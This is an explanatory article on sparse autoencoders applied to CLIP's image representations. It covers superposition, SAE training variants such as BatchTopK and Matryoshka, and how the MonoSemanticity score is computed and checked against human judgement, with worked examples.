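# Sparse autoencoders and monosemantic neurons in vision-language models such as CLIP, and how monosemanticity is measured against human judgement

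## What is a monosemantic neuron, and why are few of CLIP's own neurons monosemantic?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal activity of a larger one using many units, only a few of which are active for any given input. Researchers hope that each SAE unit will represent a single concept, such as "parrot", because the larger network's own units tend to mix several. A unit that responds to one concept is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. SAEs became popular through work on language models, and researchers have since applied them to vision-language models, which relate images to text. They now need a way to tell whether a unit in these models has one meaning, and whether people looking at the same evidence would agree.

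### CLIP and the vectors inside it

Much of this work uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI announced in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, so that a picture and its caption would have similar embeddings. Two embeddings are similar if they have a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Whatever the arrows' lengths, it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point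 in opposite directions.

A training batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of a picture with a caption, of which only N are real. Each training step raises the cosine similarity of the real combinations and lowers that of the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had more than a billion wrong combinations. Training uses no list of object categories, but CLIP can classify pictures afterwards by embedding the names of the candidate classes and picking the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, an older image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

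Radford and colleagues built CLIP's image encoder in two designs, five ResNets (networks that slide small filters across the picture) and three vision transformers. The SAE studies mostly concern the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The transformer cuts the picture into squares, turns each square into a vector called a patch token, and adds one more vector, the class token or CLS token, that belongs to no square. All the tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end of the stack, the CLS token summarizes the whole image, and CLIP uses a last linear map,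 the projection, to turn it into the embedding it compares with the caption's.

The large CLIP model often used in SAE research cuts a picture 336 pixels wide into 14-pixel squares, which become 576 patch tokens, and adds one CLS token. It has 24 layers. Each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers until the projection reduces the CLS token to 768. These numbers are activations, and this literature calls each coordinate of the vector a neuron. The CLS token therefore has 1,024 neurons after each layer, and each picture gives every one of them a value. These are CLIP's own neurons, also called raw neurons.

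### One concept or several

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running many thousands of images through the model and looking at the ones that activate it most, called its top-activating images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compares these images for a raw CLIP neuron and a neuron in an SAE trained on the same layer. The CLIP neuron's images show all sorts of objects, including cellphones and rulers, while the SAE neuron's show parrots.

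The raw neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers might be detecting flat, oblong things, in which case it could count as monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves "polysemantic" for neurons that fire for many *unrelated* features, and calls neurons that fire for many different types of feature "multifaceted". The weakness in this definition is that someone has to judge which features are unrelated, and for any one neuron that judgement can go either way. Pach and colleagues therefore wanted a numerical measure of monosemanticity, and a check of that measure against human judgement.

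The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly they activate the neuron, and it cannot exceed 1. The paper scored raw neurons in the CLS token after four different layers and in the output of the projection. The best neuron in each of these five places scored 0.01. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the average was 0.0135 in all five, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less. So none of these raw neurons stands out as monosemantic, at least by this score.

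Earlier work had already found interpretable neurons in CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes several in one of the ResNet versions, including a "Spider-Man" neuron. It responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing. Others respond to a famous person, a region of the world or an art style. According to *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, the majority of neurons in that model were "readily interpretable". CLIP can also often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the team could not find a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination of a "California" neuron and a "city" neuron. They guessed that the model encodes the city as a direction in the space of activations, or as something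 more complicated.

### Why a coordinate mixes concepts

A network can represent a concept as a direction that doesn't coincide with any coordinate, so it can represent more concepts than it has coordinates. Suppose a network has two coordinates and must represent three concepts, cellphone, ruler and parrot. It has too few coordinates to give each concept its own, but it can give each a direction, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart: cellphone at (0.5, 0.87), ruler at (0.5, −0.87) and parrot at (−1, 0). A picture with several of the objects in it is represented by the sum of their arrows.

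| Picture contains | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Reading along the cellphone direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| cellphone | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| ruler | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| parrot | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| cellphone and ruler | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When single-object pictures are sorted by the first coordinate, cellphones and rulers tie at the top, so this neuron is polysemantic. The second coordinate also responds to both, rising for cellphones and falling for rulers. Together, however, the two coordinates still contain enough information to identify a cellphone. The last column shows the result of multiplying each picture's coordinates by those of the cellphone arrow and adding the products. For pictures of one object, the result is 1 if the object is a cellphone and −0.5 otherwise, so a network that sets negative values to zero, as the common ReLU function does, recovers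 the concept exactly. The bottom two rows show that this method is less reliable for pictures of several objects. When a cellphone appears with a ruler, the result falls to 0.5. When all three objects appear, their arrows cancel and the picture has the same coordinates as an empty one.

In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. This helps only if concepts are sparse, meaning that any one input contains few of them, because overlapping concepts then rarely appear together and interfere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare concepts are the natural candidates for overlapping storage, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less.

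Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained very small networks to represent five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions and then recover them, and they varied how often each feature was present. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real networks have far more dimensions. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a vector of 1,024 numbers could in principle hold far more than 1,024 concepts with little interference. These results don't settle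 whether CLIP does this. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, treats superposition as something that permissive architectures allow and other designs might prevent.

Superposition is only one of two reasons a raw neuron can be a mixture of concepts, and in a vision transformer it may not be the main one. The other is that nothing ties concepts to individual coordinates. In the convolutional layers of a ResNet, a function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which gives training some incentive to align concepts with coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and they list the residual stream of a transformer among the representations that lack one. Without a privileged basis, one can transform all the vectors, undo the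 transformation in the weights that read them, and get a model that computes the same thing with different coordinates. CLIP's final embedding clearly lacks one too, because its training depends only on the angles between picture embeddings and caption embeddings, and rotating both sets together leaves every angle unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate there to represent "parrot".

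Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, but Pach and colleagues apply it to any coordinate, including those of the residual stream. This probably explains much of the difference between the uniformly low scores Pach and colleagues report for raw neurons and the many interpretable neurons Goh and colleagues found. The comparison is loose, because Pach and colleagues scored neurons with a formula, while Goh and colleagues judged them largely by inspection. Low scores for raw neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition, since a network with one interpretable direction per dimension, rotated at random, would also have coordinates that mix concepts. Outscoring the raw neurons of a vision transformer is also an easy test for an SAE. Pach and colleagues found that SAE neurons score higher even when the SAE has no more of them than the layer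 has coordinates. They attribute this to the sparsity constraint itself, and the result is consistent with the idea that part of the improvement comes from finding better axes.

### From directions to SAEs

All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which has two parts in Elhage and colleagues' version. The first is that a network's activations decompose into features that can be understood independently of each other. The second is that each feature corresponds to a direction, so the vector for a given input is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The worked example above assumed this hypothesis.

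If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the task is to find the directions that represent concepts. In 2023, two groups, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues, used SAEs to do this in language models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cunningham's group found the SAE's features less polysemantic than the directions extracted by two older statistical techniques, principal and independent component analysis, especially in the early layers. Others had already used SAEs on CLIP to build interpretable classifiers before Pach and colleagues applied them to it, but there had been no way to evaluate an SAE's neurons individually.

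The hypothesis does not guarantee that the directions mean anything to people. Elhage and colleagues define a feature without reference to human understanding, so that a chemical structure no chemist has described would count if AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, relied on it. Chiaburu and colleagues use a version of the hypothesis that does include human meaning, and they raise the same concern about vision SAEs. SAE researchers commonly optimise for more directions than dimensions, for directions that are nearly perpendicular, and for few active directions per input. A set of directions can meet all three conditions and still match no concept people would recognise. Some concepts may also occupy planes or curved surfaces rather than single directions, and an SAE would have to break these into pieces. Deciding whether a given SAE neuron means something to people therefore requires human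 judgement, or a stand-in validated against it.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Asking people is less simple than it sounds, because a neuron can be interpretable in at least three ways.

In one sense, a neuron is monosemantic if the images that activate it most strongly look alike. Pach and colleagues accordingly define monosemanticity as the similarity between the inputs that strongly activate a neuron. This definition is practical because a computer can estimate that similarity for thousands of neurons, given a way to measure how alike two images are.

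People may also be able to name the concept, or to say where in a picture it appears. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) treats these as separate abilities and tests each with its own task. In the naming task, which measures "semanticity", participants study what activates a feature and describe it in their own words. In the locating task, which measures "localizability", they click on the spot in a new picture where they expect the feature to fire. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. "Indoors" is easy to name, but a photograph of a kitchen has no particular spot to click on for it. A participant might also reliably point to one kind of curved, glossy edge without having a word for it.

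Whether an SAE neuron can locate a concept in an image also depends on which vectors the SAE was trained on. With CLS tokens, a neuron gives one value for the whole image, so its activation alone cannot show where the concept is, whereas with patch tokens it gives a value for each patch. Pach and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on CLS tokens and Colin and colleagues trained theirs on patch tokens, so the two groups' neurons differ in this respect.

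A neuron can be easy to name even when the images that activate it look different. The Spider-Man neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, a printed word and a man in a red and blue costume. Whether a similarity score rates it as monosemantic depends on whether the model used to compare the images places those three close together.

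## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image representations?

Training an SAE leaves CLIP unchanged. Researchers run a large set of images through the trained CLIP model, save the activation vectors from one layer, and train the SAE to encode each vector using a few active neurons and then approximately reconstruct it. The training uses no labels, so what the neurons represent depends on the loss and on which vectors and images the researchers use.

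### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector v into a list a of SAE activations, and a decoder, which turns a into v̂, an approximation of v. In the form that Pach and colleagues use, the two steps are

a = σ(W(v − b))

v̂ = Da + b

W and D are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned vector, and σ is a function that sets many values to zero. The vector v has d coordinates, and a has one activation for each SAE neuron. The number of SAE neurons is the width, ω, and ω divided by d is the expansion factor. Each column of D is one neuron's direction in CLIP's activation space. The decoder therefore adds up the directions of the active neurons, each multiplied by its activation. The linear representation hypothesis describes an activation vector as the same kind of sum.

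Training adjusts W, D and b to lower a loss, which for one vector is

L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λS(a)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. S(a) is a penalty that grows with the activity of the neurons, and λ sets its weight. Some such pressure is necessary because an SAE can reconstruct vectors well without its neurons being interpretable. For example, an SAE that uses ReLU and has twice as many neurons as the vector has coordinates could give each coordinate two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. It would reproduce every vector perfectly, but its neurons would be no easier to interpret than CLIP's own.

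As an example, a tiny SAE has two input coordinates and three neurons, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) for cellphone, (0.8, −0.6) for ruler and (−1, 0) for parrot. (These differ from the directions in the earlier example only to keep the arithmetic simple.) The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and b is (0.4, 0.2). A picture of a large cellphone and a small ruler has the activation vector (3, 2).

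1. Subtracting b gives (2.6, 1.8).
2. The encoder multiplies this by each direction. Cellphone gets 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3, ruler gets 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1, and parrot gets −2.6.
3. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which leaves activations of 3, 1 and 0.
4. The decoder computes 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8), and adding b back gives (3, 2).

The reconstruction is exact here, which never happens in practice. The first raw coordinate increases for both cellphones and rulers, but the SAE has a separate neuron for each.

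### Keeping most neurons at zero

The most direct penalty would be the number of active neurons, known as L0, but gradient descent can't use it because it doesn't change when an activation moves slightly. Early SAEs instead used the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE of this kind on CLIP. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that the L1 penalty suppresses the activations and so harms reconstruction. In the example, with λ at 0.4, the exact activations of 3 and 1 give a loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Lowering both by 0.2 adds 0.08 to the squared error but takes 0.16 off the penalty, so the loss falls to 1.52 and training moves the activations away from their exact values.

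A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and researchers can choose the number of active neurons directly. But this number is the same for every image, whether it shows a crowded street or a blank wall. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × K largest activations across a batch of n inputs. The number of active neurons can then vary between images, and K is only the average.

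The table adds a second picture to the example, a faint parrot with the vector (0, 0.2), so that the two form a batch. Each cell lists the activations of the cellphone, ruler and parrot neurons.

| Method | Cellphone and ruler | Faint parrot |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.4 |
| L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 (values that minimise the loss) | 2.8, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.4 |
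| BatchTopK with K = 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

TopK and BatchTopK each keep two activations across the two pictures. TopK drops the ruler, which adds 1 to the squared error, while BatchTopK drops the faint parrot, which adds only 0.16. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar advantage on two language models, where BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK did with the same average number of active neurons. With BatchTopK, some inputs activated a single neuron and others more than 80. An input with only weak activations can lose all of them, as the parrot picture does.

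Selecting activations across a batch at test time would make a picture's activations depend on the other pictures in the batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold. They average the smallest activation kept in each of several batches, then set every activation below that average to zero. Pach and colleagues estimate a separate threshold for each neuron. As printed, their formula also subtracts the threshold from the activations that exceed it, whereas Bussmann and colleagues leave those activations unchanged.

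Hard limits like these can leave some neurons permanently unused, or "dead", because a neuron that is never selected contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so gets no training signal from the main loss. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, which measures how well the most strongly activated dead neurons, usually 512, reconstruct the error left by the live neurons. Training adds this loss to the main loss with a small weight, usually 1/32.

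### Matryoshka SAEs

Sparsity can also push a wide SAE away from the concepts people would recognise. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 neurons, one neuron fired for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 neurons, the corresponding neuron no longer fired for "Lily", because a new neuron fired for that name alone. If the new neuron's direction already includes "female", it can represent "Lily" without the general neuron also firing, which makes the code sparser but means the general neuron no longer covers all female words.

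This is called feature absorption, and on images it might produce a "dog" neuron that doesn't fire for spaniels. In feature splitting, specific concepts completely replace a general one. For example, the SAE might have separate neurons for commas, full stops and question marks but none for "punctuation mark". Independent concepts that often occur together can also merge, so that the SAE has a "red triangle" neuron but none for "red" or "triangle". All three problems let the SAE use fewer active neurons, and they get worse as the SAE gets wider.

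A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, counters this by changing the reconstruction term. It puts the neurons in a fixed order and uses several group sizes m. The loss then becomes

L = Σ ‖v − v̂(m)‖²

where v̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m neurons alone and the sum runs over the group sizes. The smallest group has few neurons with which to cover every image, so broad concepts serve it best. A "dog" neuron in that group has to fire for spaniels too, because any spaniel neuron in a later group cannot help with the group's own reconstruction. The method still needs one of the earlier ways to impose sparsity, and Pach and colleagues combine it with BatchTopK. Their groups contain the first 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the neurons. In an SAE with 12,288 neurons, these are the first 768, the first 2,304, the first 5,376 and the whole set.

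Pach and colleagues also tested whether the order of the neurons matches a human-defined hierarchy. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things with a biological taxonomy, and chose group sizes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each neuron, they paired up the 16 images that activated it most and found the lowest taxonomic level shared by the two species in each pair. The average depth of this shared level rose from 2.92 for neurons added in the second group to 4.06 for those added in the last, so later neurons tended to respond to more closely related species. But the three neurons in the first group, which should have been the broadest, averaged 3.33.

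### Which vectors and which images

The settings that Pach and colleagues used for their main experiments on CLIP serve as a reference point for later studies.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Explained model | CLIP ViT-L/14, with images 336 pixels wide |
| Vectors | CLS tokens after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and the output of the final projection |
| Images | ImageNet |
| SAE types | BatchTopK, with and without the Matryoshka loss |
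| K | 20 |
| Expansion factors | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 |
| Training | 100,000 steps with batches of 4,096 vectors |

They trained a separate SAE for each combination of layer, type and expansion factor. Widths ran from 1,024 to 65,536 neurons for the four layers, and from 768 to 49,152 for the projection, whose output has fewer dimensions. The learning rate started at 16/(125√ω), where ω is the number of neurons, so it was lower for wider SAEs, falling from 0.004 at 1,024 neurons to 0.0005 at 65,536. They ran all the training on a single GPU.

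Neurons trained on CLS tokens can represent what CLIP encodes about the whole image, such as the main object or the kind of scene. They can represent a small object in a corner only if the CLS token retains some information about it. Neurons trained on patch tokens can represent textures and parts of objects. Their activations show only roughly where these features appear, because attention has already mixed information from other patches into each token. To get a single value per image, Chiaburu and colleagues take the largest activation among the patches.

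Pach and colleagues trained on patch tokens only when they had to, which was for image encoders without a CLS token and for their steering experiments on LLaVA, a language model that takes CLIP's patch tokens as its image input. In both cases they used two random patch tokens from each image, so most patches were left out of training.

The choice of layer determines how much of CLIP's processing the vectors reflect. After layer 11, the CLS token has passed through only about half of the network. If an SAE is trained on the output of the final projection, its directions lie in the same space as embedded text, so one can look up the words nearest to a neuron's direction.

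The image set matters because an SAE can only separate concepts that vary across its training images. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so training on it favours features that distinguish breeds, and Pach and colleagues mention a golden retriever neuron. Rao and colleagues used CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images from the web. Their SAE-based classifier did especially well at recognising scenes. They suggest this is because CC3M represents the coarser concepts needed for scenes better than the animal body parts that matter more for ImageNet.

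The 100,000 training steps use about 410 million vectors, so the CLS token of each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images comes up about 320 times. With K = 20 neurons active per image, the average neuron is active for about 25,000 of those images in an SAE with 1,024 neurons. In an SAE with 65,536 neurons, it is active for about 390, which is less than a third of the images in a typical ImageNet class. With the same K, the average neuron in a very wide SAE therefore responds to far fewer images, which may or may not form a category that people would recognise.

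### Checks on a trained SAE

The standard check on reconstruction is R², the share of the variance in the activation vectors that the SAE recovers:

R² = 1 − (total squared error) / (total squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

Explained variance is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average vector. Across the layers and widths in the table above, Pach and colleagues report values from 67.2% to 79.1% for BatchTopK and from 63.9% to 78.2% for the Matryoshka version, which is usually slightly lower at the same width. The SAEs therefore fail to reconstruct between about 21% and 36% of the variance in CLIP's representations, and any concepts in that remainder have no neuron.

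Allowing more active neurons raises R². In one series it went from 31.3% with K = 1 to 74.9% with K = 50. (The paper labels these SAEs as having expansion factor 16, but the result for K = 20, 66.8%, is the one it gives elsewhere for expansion factor 1. The series probably comes from the narrower SAE.)

L0, the number of active neurons, shows whether the SAE is as sparse as intended. With K = 20, Pach and colleagues measured average L0 values between 19.2 and 25.1 using the test-time thresholds.

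A high R² means little without L0. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP that explain more than 99% of the variance on ImageNet. They also call their design a Matryoshka SAE, but it nests values of K, whereas the one above nests groups of neurons. During training it reconstructs each vector several times, with K set to successive powers of two, and adds up the errors. At test time they remove the limit on active neurons and keep only the ReLU. The paper uses "L0" for the share of neurons at zero, so a higher value means a sparser code. In the sparser of their two versions, with 6,144 neurons, that share is 82.9%. About 1,050 neurons are therefore active for an average image, more than the 768 coordinates of the vector they reconstruct. Reconstructing an image's vector with 1,050 neurons is much easier than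 with 20, but the result is much harder for a person to interpret.

The variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct does not always matter for the tasks CLIP is used for. One of the TopK SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained for comparison left 17% of the variance unexplained. A classifier they trained on CLIP's original embeddings still chose the same class for 93% of the images when given the reconstructed embeddings instead.

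The other common check is to count dead neurons, which never fire and so waste width. The same TopK SAE had 335 dead neurons out of 6,144 on its training images but none on ImageNet, so a neuron can be dead on one set of images and active on another. In a Matryoshka SAE with 12,288 neurons, Pach and colleagues found only 10 that were active for fewer than 16 images. They also compared the top-activating images of the remaining neurons, and of more than 75 million pairs of neurons, only about 16,000 shared any images. They took this to suggest that the neurons represent different concepts. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because two neurons could respond to different photographs of spaniels and share no images.

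An SAE can do well on all of these checks without having neurons that mean anything to people. CLIP's raw neurons have an R² of 100% by definition. Merging "red" and "triangle" into one neuron lowers L0 without worsening reconstruction, and the merged neuron is not dead. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda evaluated BatchTopK only on reconstruction and sparsity, and inferred from its resemblance to TopK that its neurons would be about as interpretable. The checks are still useful for ruling SAEs out, because if R² is very low, even perfectly clear neurons describe only a small part of what CLIP represents.

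### How neurons get names

Training does not label the neurons. Someone can look at a neuron's top-activating images and choose a label, as Pach and colleagues did for a "pencil" neuron, but this is slow for an SAE with thousands of neurons. Rao and colleagues automated the labelling for SAEs trained on CLIP's final embedding. They embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each neuron the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's direction. This is like choosing a one-word caption for an image that contains only the neuron's concept.

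The method always returns a word, even when the vocabulary has no good one. Rao and colleagues found two neurons that were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each neuron got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the neurons were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a prominent bridge of the matching type. A name like "prague" would mislead anyone who hadn't seen the images. People in their user study found neurons with low cosine similarity less consistent, so a low score gives some warning.

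Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same method but added a validation step. They named one neuron "smile", with a similarity of 0.59, and its top images and captions both depict people smiling. Only 140 of the thousands of neurons in that SAE received a valid name. We can't tell from the count alone whether the rest have no clear meaning or have one that no single word in the vocabulary expresses.

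Outside the final embedding, a neuron's direction doesn't lie in the space of CLIP's text embeddings, so it can't be compared directly with words. Chiaburu and colleagues instead have one model caption each part of the neuron's top-activating images. They then give a language model the captions and the neuron's activations and ask it what the active parts have in common.

### SAEs on CLIP since 2024

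Rao and colleagues needed named concepts because they were building a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores an image on named concepts and then combines the scores linearly. Builders of such models usually choose the concepts in advance, often by asking a language model, and have no guarantee that CLIP can detect them. Rao and colleagues instead used an SAE to get the concepts from CLIP's own activations. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, their classifier reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 80.2% for a linear classifier that used the embedding directly. They could also edit the classifier by removing concepts. They trained a version on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, and tested it on photographs without that pattern. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised its accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. They also mention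 a project from the same period that had trained an SAE on CLIP's image encoder and concentrated on the SAE's statistical properties.

Hyesu Lim and colleagues moved from whole images to patches with PatchSAE, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024). They used it to compare the original CLIP with a version adapted to new tasks and see how adaptation changes the use of visual concepts. Stevens, Chao and colleagues also worked with patches in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025). They objected that existing methods either found interpretable features without testing whether these influence the model, or edited the model without interpretable controls. With their framework, a researcher can use the SAE to form a hypothesis about a feature from images and then test it by changing the feature.

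Zaigrajew and colleagues applied their SAE to a classifier that predicts gender from CLIP's embeddings of celebrity portraits. Raising the "bearded" or "glasses" neuron moved the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" moved it towards female. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) treats the association between blonde hair and being female as a fault to correct, and reports that suppressing blondeness improved gender classification on those portraits.

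They also found that an SAE for the final embedding can be trained without images. One trained only on CC3M's captions explained 99.2% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet pictures, while its counterpart trained on images explained 94% of the variance in caption embeddings. This is further evidence that CLIP's image and caption embeddings share many directions, although these SAEs are the ones with around a thousand active neurons.

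Most of these studies supported their claims about meaning with selected examples or success on a task. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) wrote that vision SAEs were still evaluated mainly with qualitative examples and structural measures such as sparsity and reconstruction. Rao and colleagues had asked people about a sample of neurons, but a user study is too slow to repeat for every layer, width and value of K.

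## How does the MonoSemanticity score work?

Pach and colleagues designed the MonoSemanticity score (MS) to measure automatically how similar the images that activate a neuron are. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly. A neuron that responds only to parrots should score higher than one that responds to both cellphones and rulers, because two photographs of parrots resemble each other more than a cellphone resembles a ruler.

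The similarities come from a separate image model, called the reference encoder. In the published paper, this encoder is DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without captions or labels. The images being compared come from outside the SAE's training set. For CLIP, they are ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.

### From images to a score

1. The reference encoder turns each image into an embedding.
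2. For every pair of images n and m, sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. With 50,000 images there are about 1.25 billion pairs. These similarities don't depend on the neuron, so the same ones serve for all neurons.
3. The explained model, with the SAE attached if the neuron belongs to one, gives the neuron's activation aₙ on each image. Min-max normalisation rescales these activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: uₙ = (aₙ − min) / (max − min).
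4. Each pair gets a weight equal to the product of its two normalised activations: rₙₘ = uₙuₘ.
5. The score is the weighted average of the similarities, with both sums running over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

The product in step 4 is large only if both images activate the neuron strongly. Two images with normalised activations of 0.5 have a weight of 0.25, and any pair that includes an image with an activation of zero has a weight of zero.

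Because step 5 divides by the total weight, multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same number leaves its score unchanged. Step 3 therefore makes no difference to a typical SAE neuron, since its lowest activation is already 0 and the division by the highest cancels out. The subtraction matters a great deal for a raw neuron, which can take negative values, because the one image with the lowest activation sets the zero point for all the others. If a raw neuron's value drops far below zero for parrots, the parrot images get the smallest weights, so this response to parrots doesn't count toward its score. That is a little arbitrary, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no preferred sign.

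A simpler score would average the similarities of the 120 pairs among the 16 top-activating images. Pach and colleagues decided against a fixed number of images because neurons differ in how specialised they are. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 koalas but more than 5,000 dogs, so the top 16 images would cover about a third of the koalas for a koala neuron but only about 0.3% of the dogs for a dog neuron. With a cut-off of 500, the koala neuron's list would have to include 450 images of other things. Weighting avoids the need for a cut-off because each neuron's activations determine how many images count. The drawback is that the score can depend on thousands of images that people inspecting the top 16 never see, and for raw neurons it depends almost entirely on those images.

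### A worked example

Suppose there are only four images: two parrots (A and B), a cellphone (C) and a ruler (D). The parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. Neuron 1 has normalised activations of (1, 0.9, 0, 0) on the four images, and neuron 2 has (1, 0.6, 0.5, 0).

| Pair | Similarity | Weight for neuron 1 | Weight for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
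| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A and D, B and D, C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total weight | | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Total of weight × similarity | | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| **MS (second total divided by first)** | | **0.80** | **0.34** |
| Second total divided by the number of pairs, 6 | | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Neuron 1's score equals the similarity of the two parrots, 0.80. It would still be 0.80 with activations of (1, 0.1, 0, 0), because when only one pair has any weight, the weight cancels. Neuron 2 also has the two parrots as its top images, but it activates at half strength on the cellphone. This adds two pairs with a similarity of 0, and their combined weight is greater than the parrot pair's.

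### Two printed formulas

The last row of the table is there because the formula differs between versions of the paper. In an earlier preprint, Pach and colleagues give a formula whose last step divides by the number of pairs, but in the NeurIPS version that step divides by the sum of the weights, as in step 5 above.

With the preprint's formula, neuron 1 would score only 0.12, and a rarely active neuron would score almost zero however clear its concept. In an SAE with 12,288 neurons and K = 20, the average neuron is active on about 80 of the 50,000 validation images. If one such neuron were fully active on 80 identical images and inactive on the rest, only 3,160 of the 1.25 billion pairs would have any weight, and its score would be about 0.0000025. Both versions of the paper report scores of up to 1.00, which fit only the second formula.

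The code that Pach and colleagues released in 2025 also divides by the sum of the weights, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) describes MS as a weighted mean. The mistake therefore seems to be in the preprint's formula and not in its results. It could still mislead anyone who implements the score from the preprint, which may well happen now that others, including Chiaburu and colleagues, use MS in their own comparisons.

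### Why CLIP's raw neurons all score the same

If a neuron has the same normalised activation c on every image, every pair of images has weight c². The weights cancel, so MS is the average similarity of all pairs.

Something close to this holds even if the activations vary. Let eₙ be the embedding of image n, scaled to length 1. For a neuron that is active on many images,

MS ≈ ‖Σ uₙeₙ / Σ uₙ‖²

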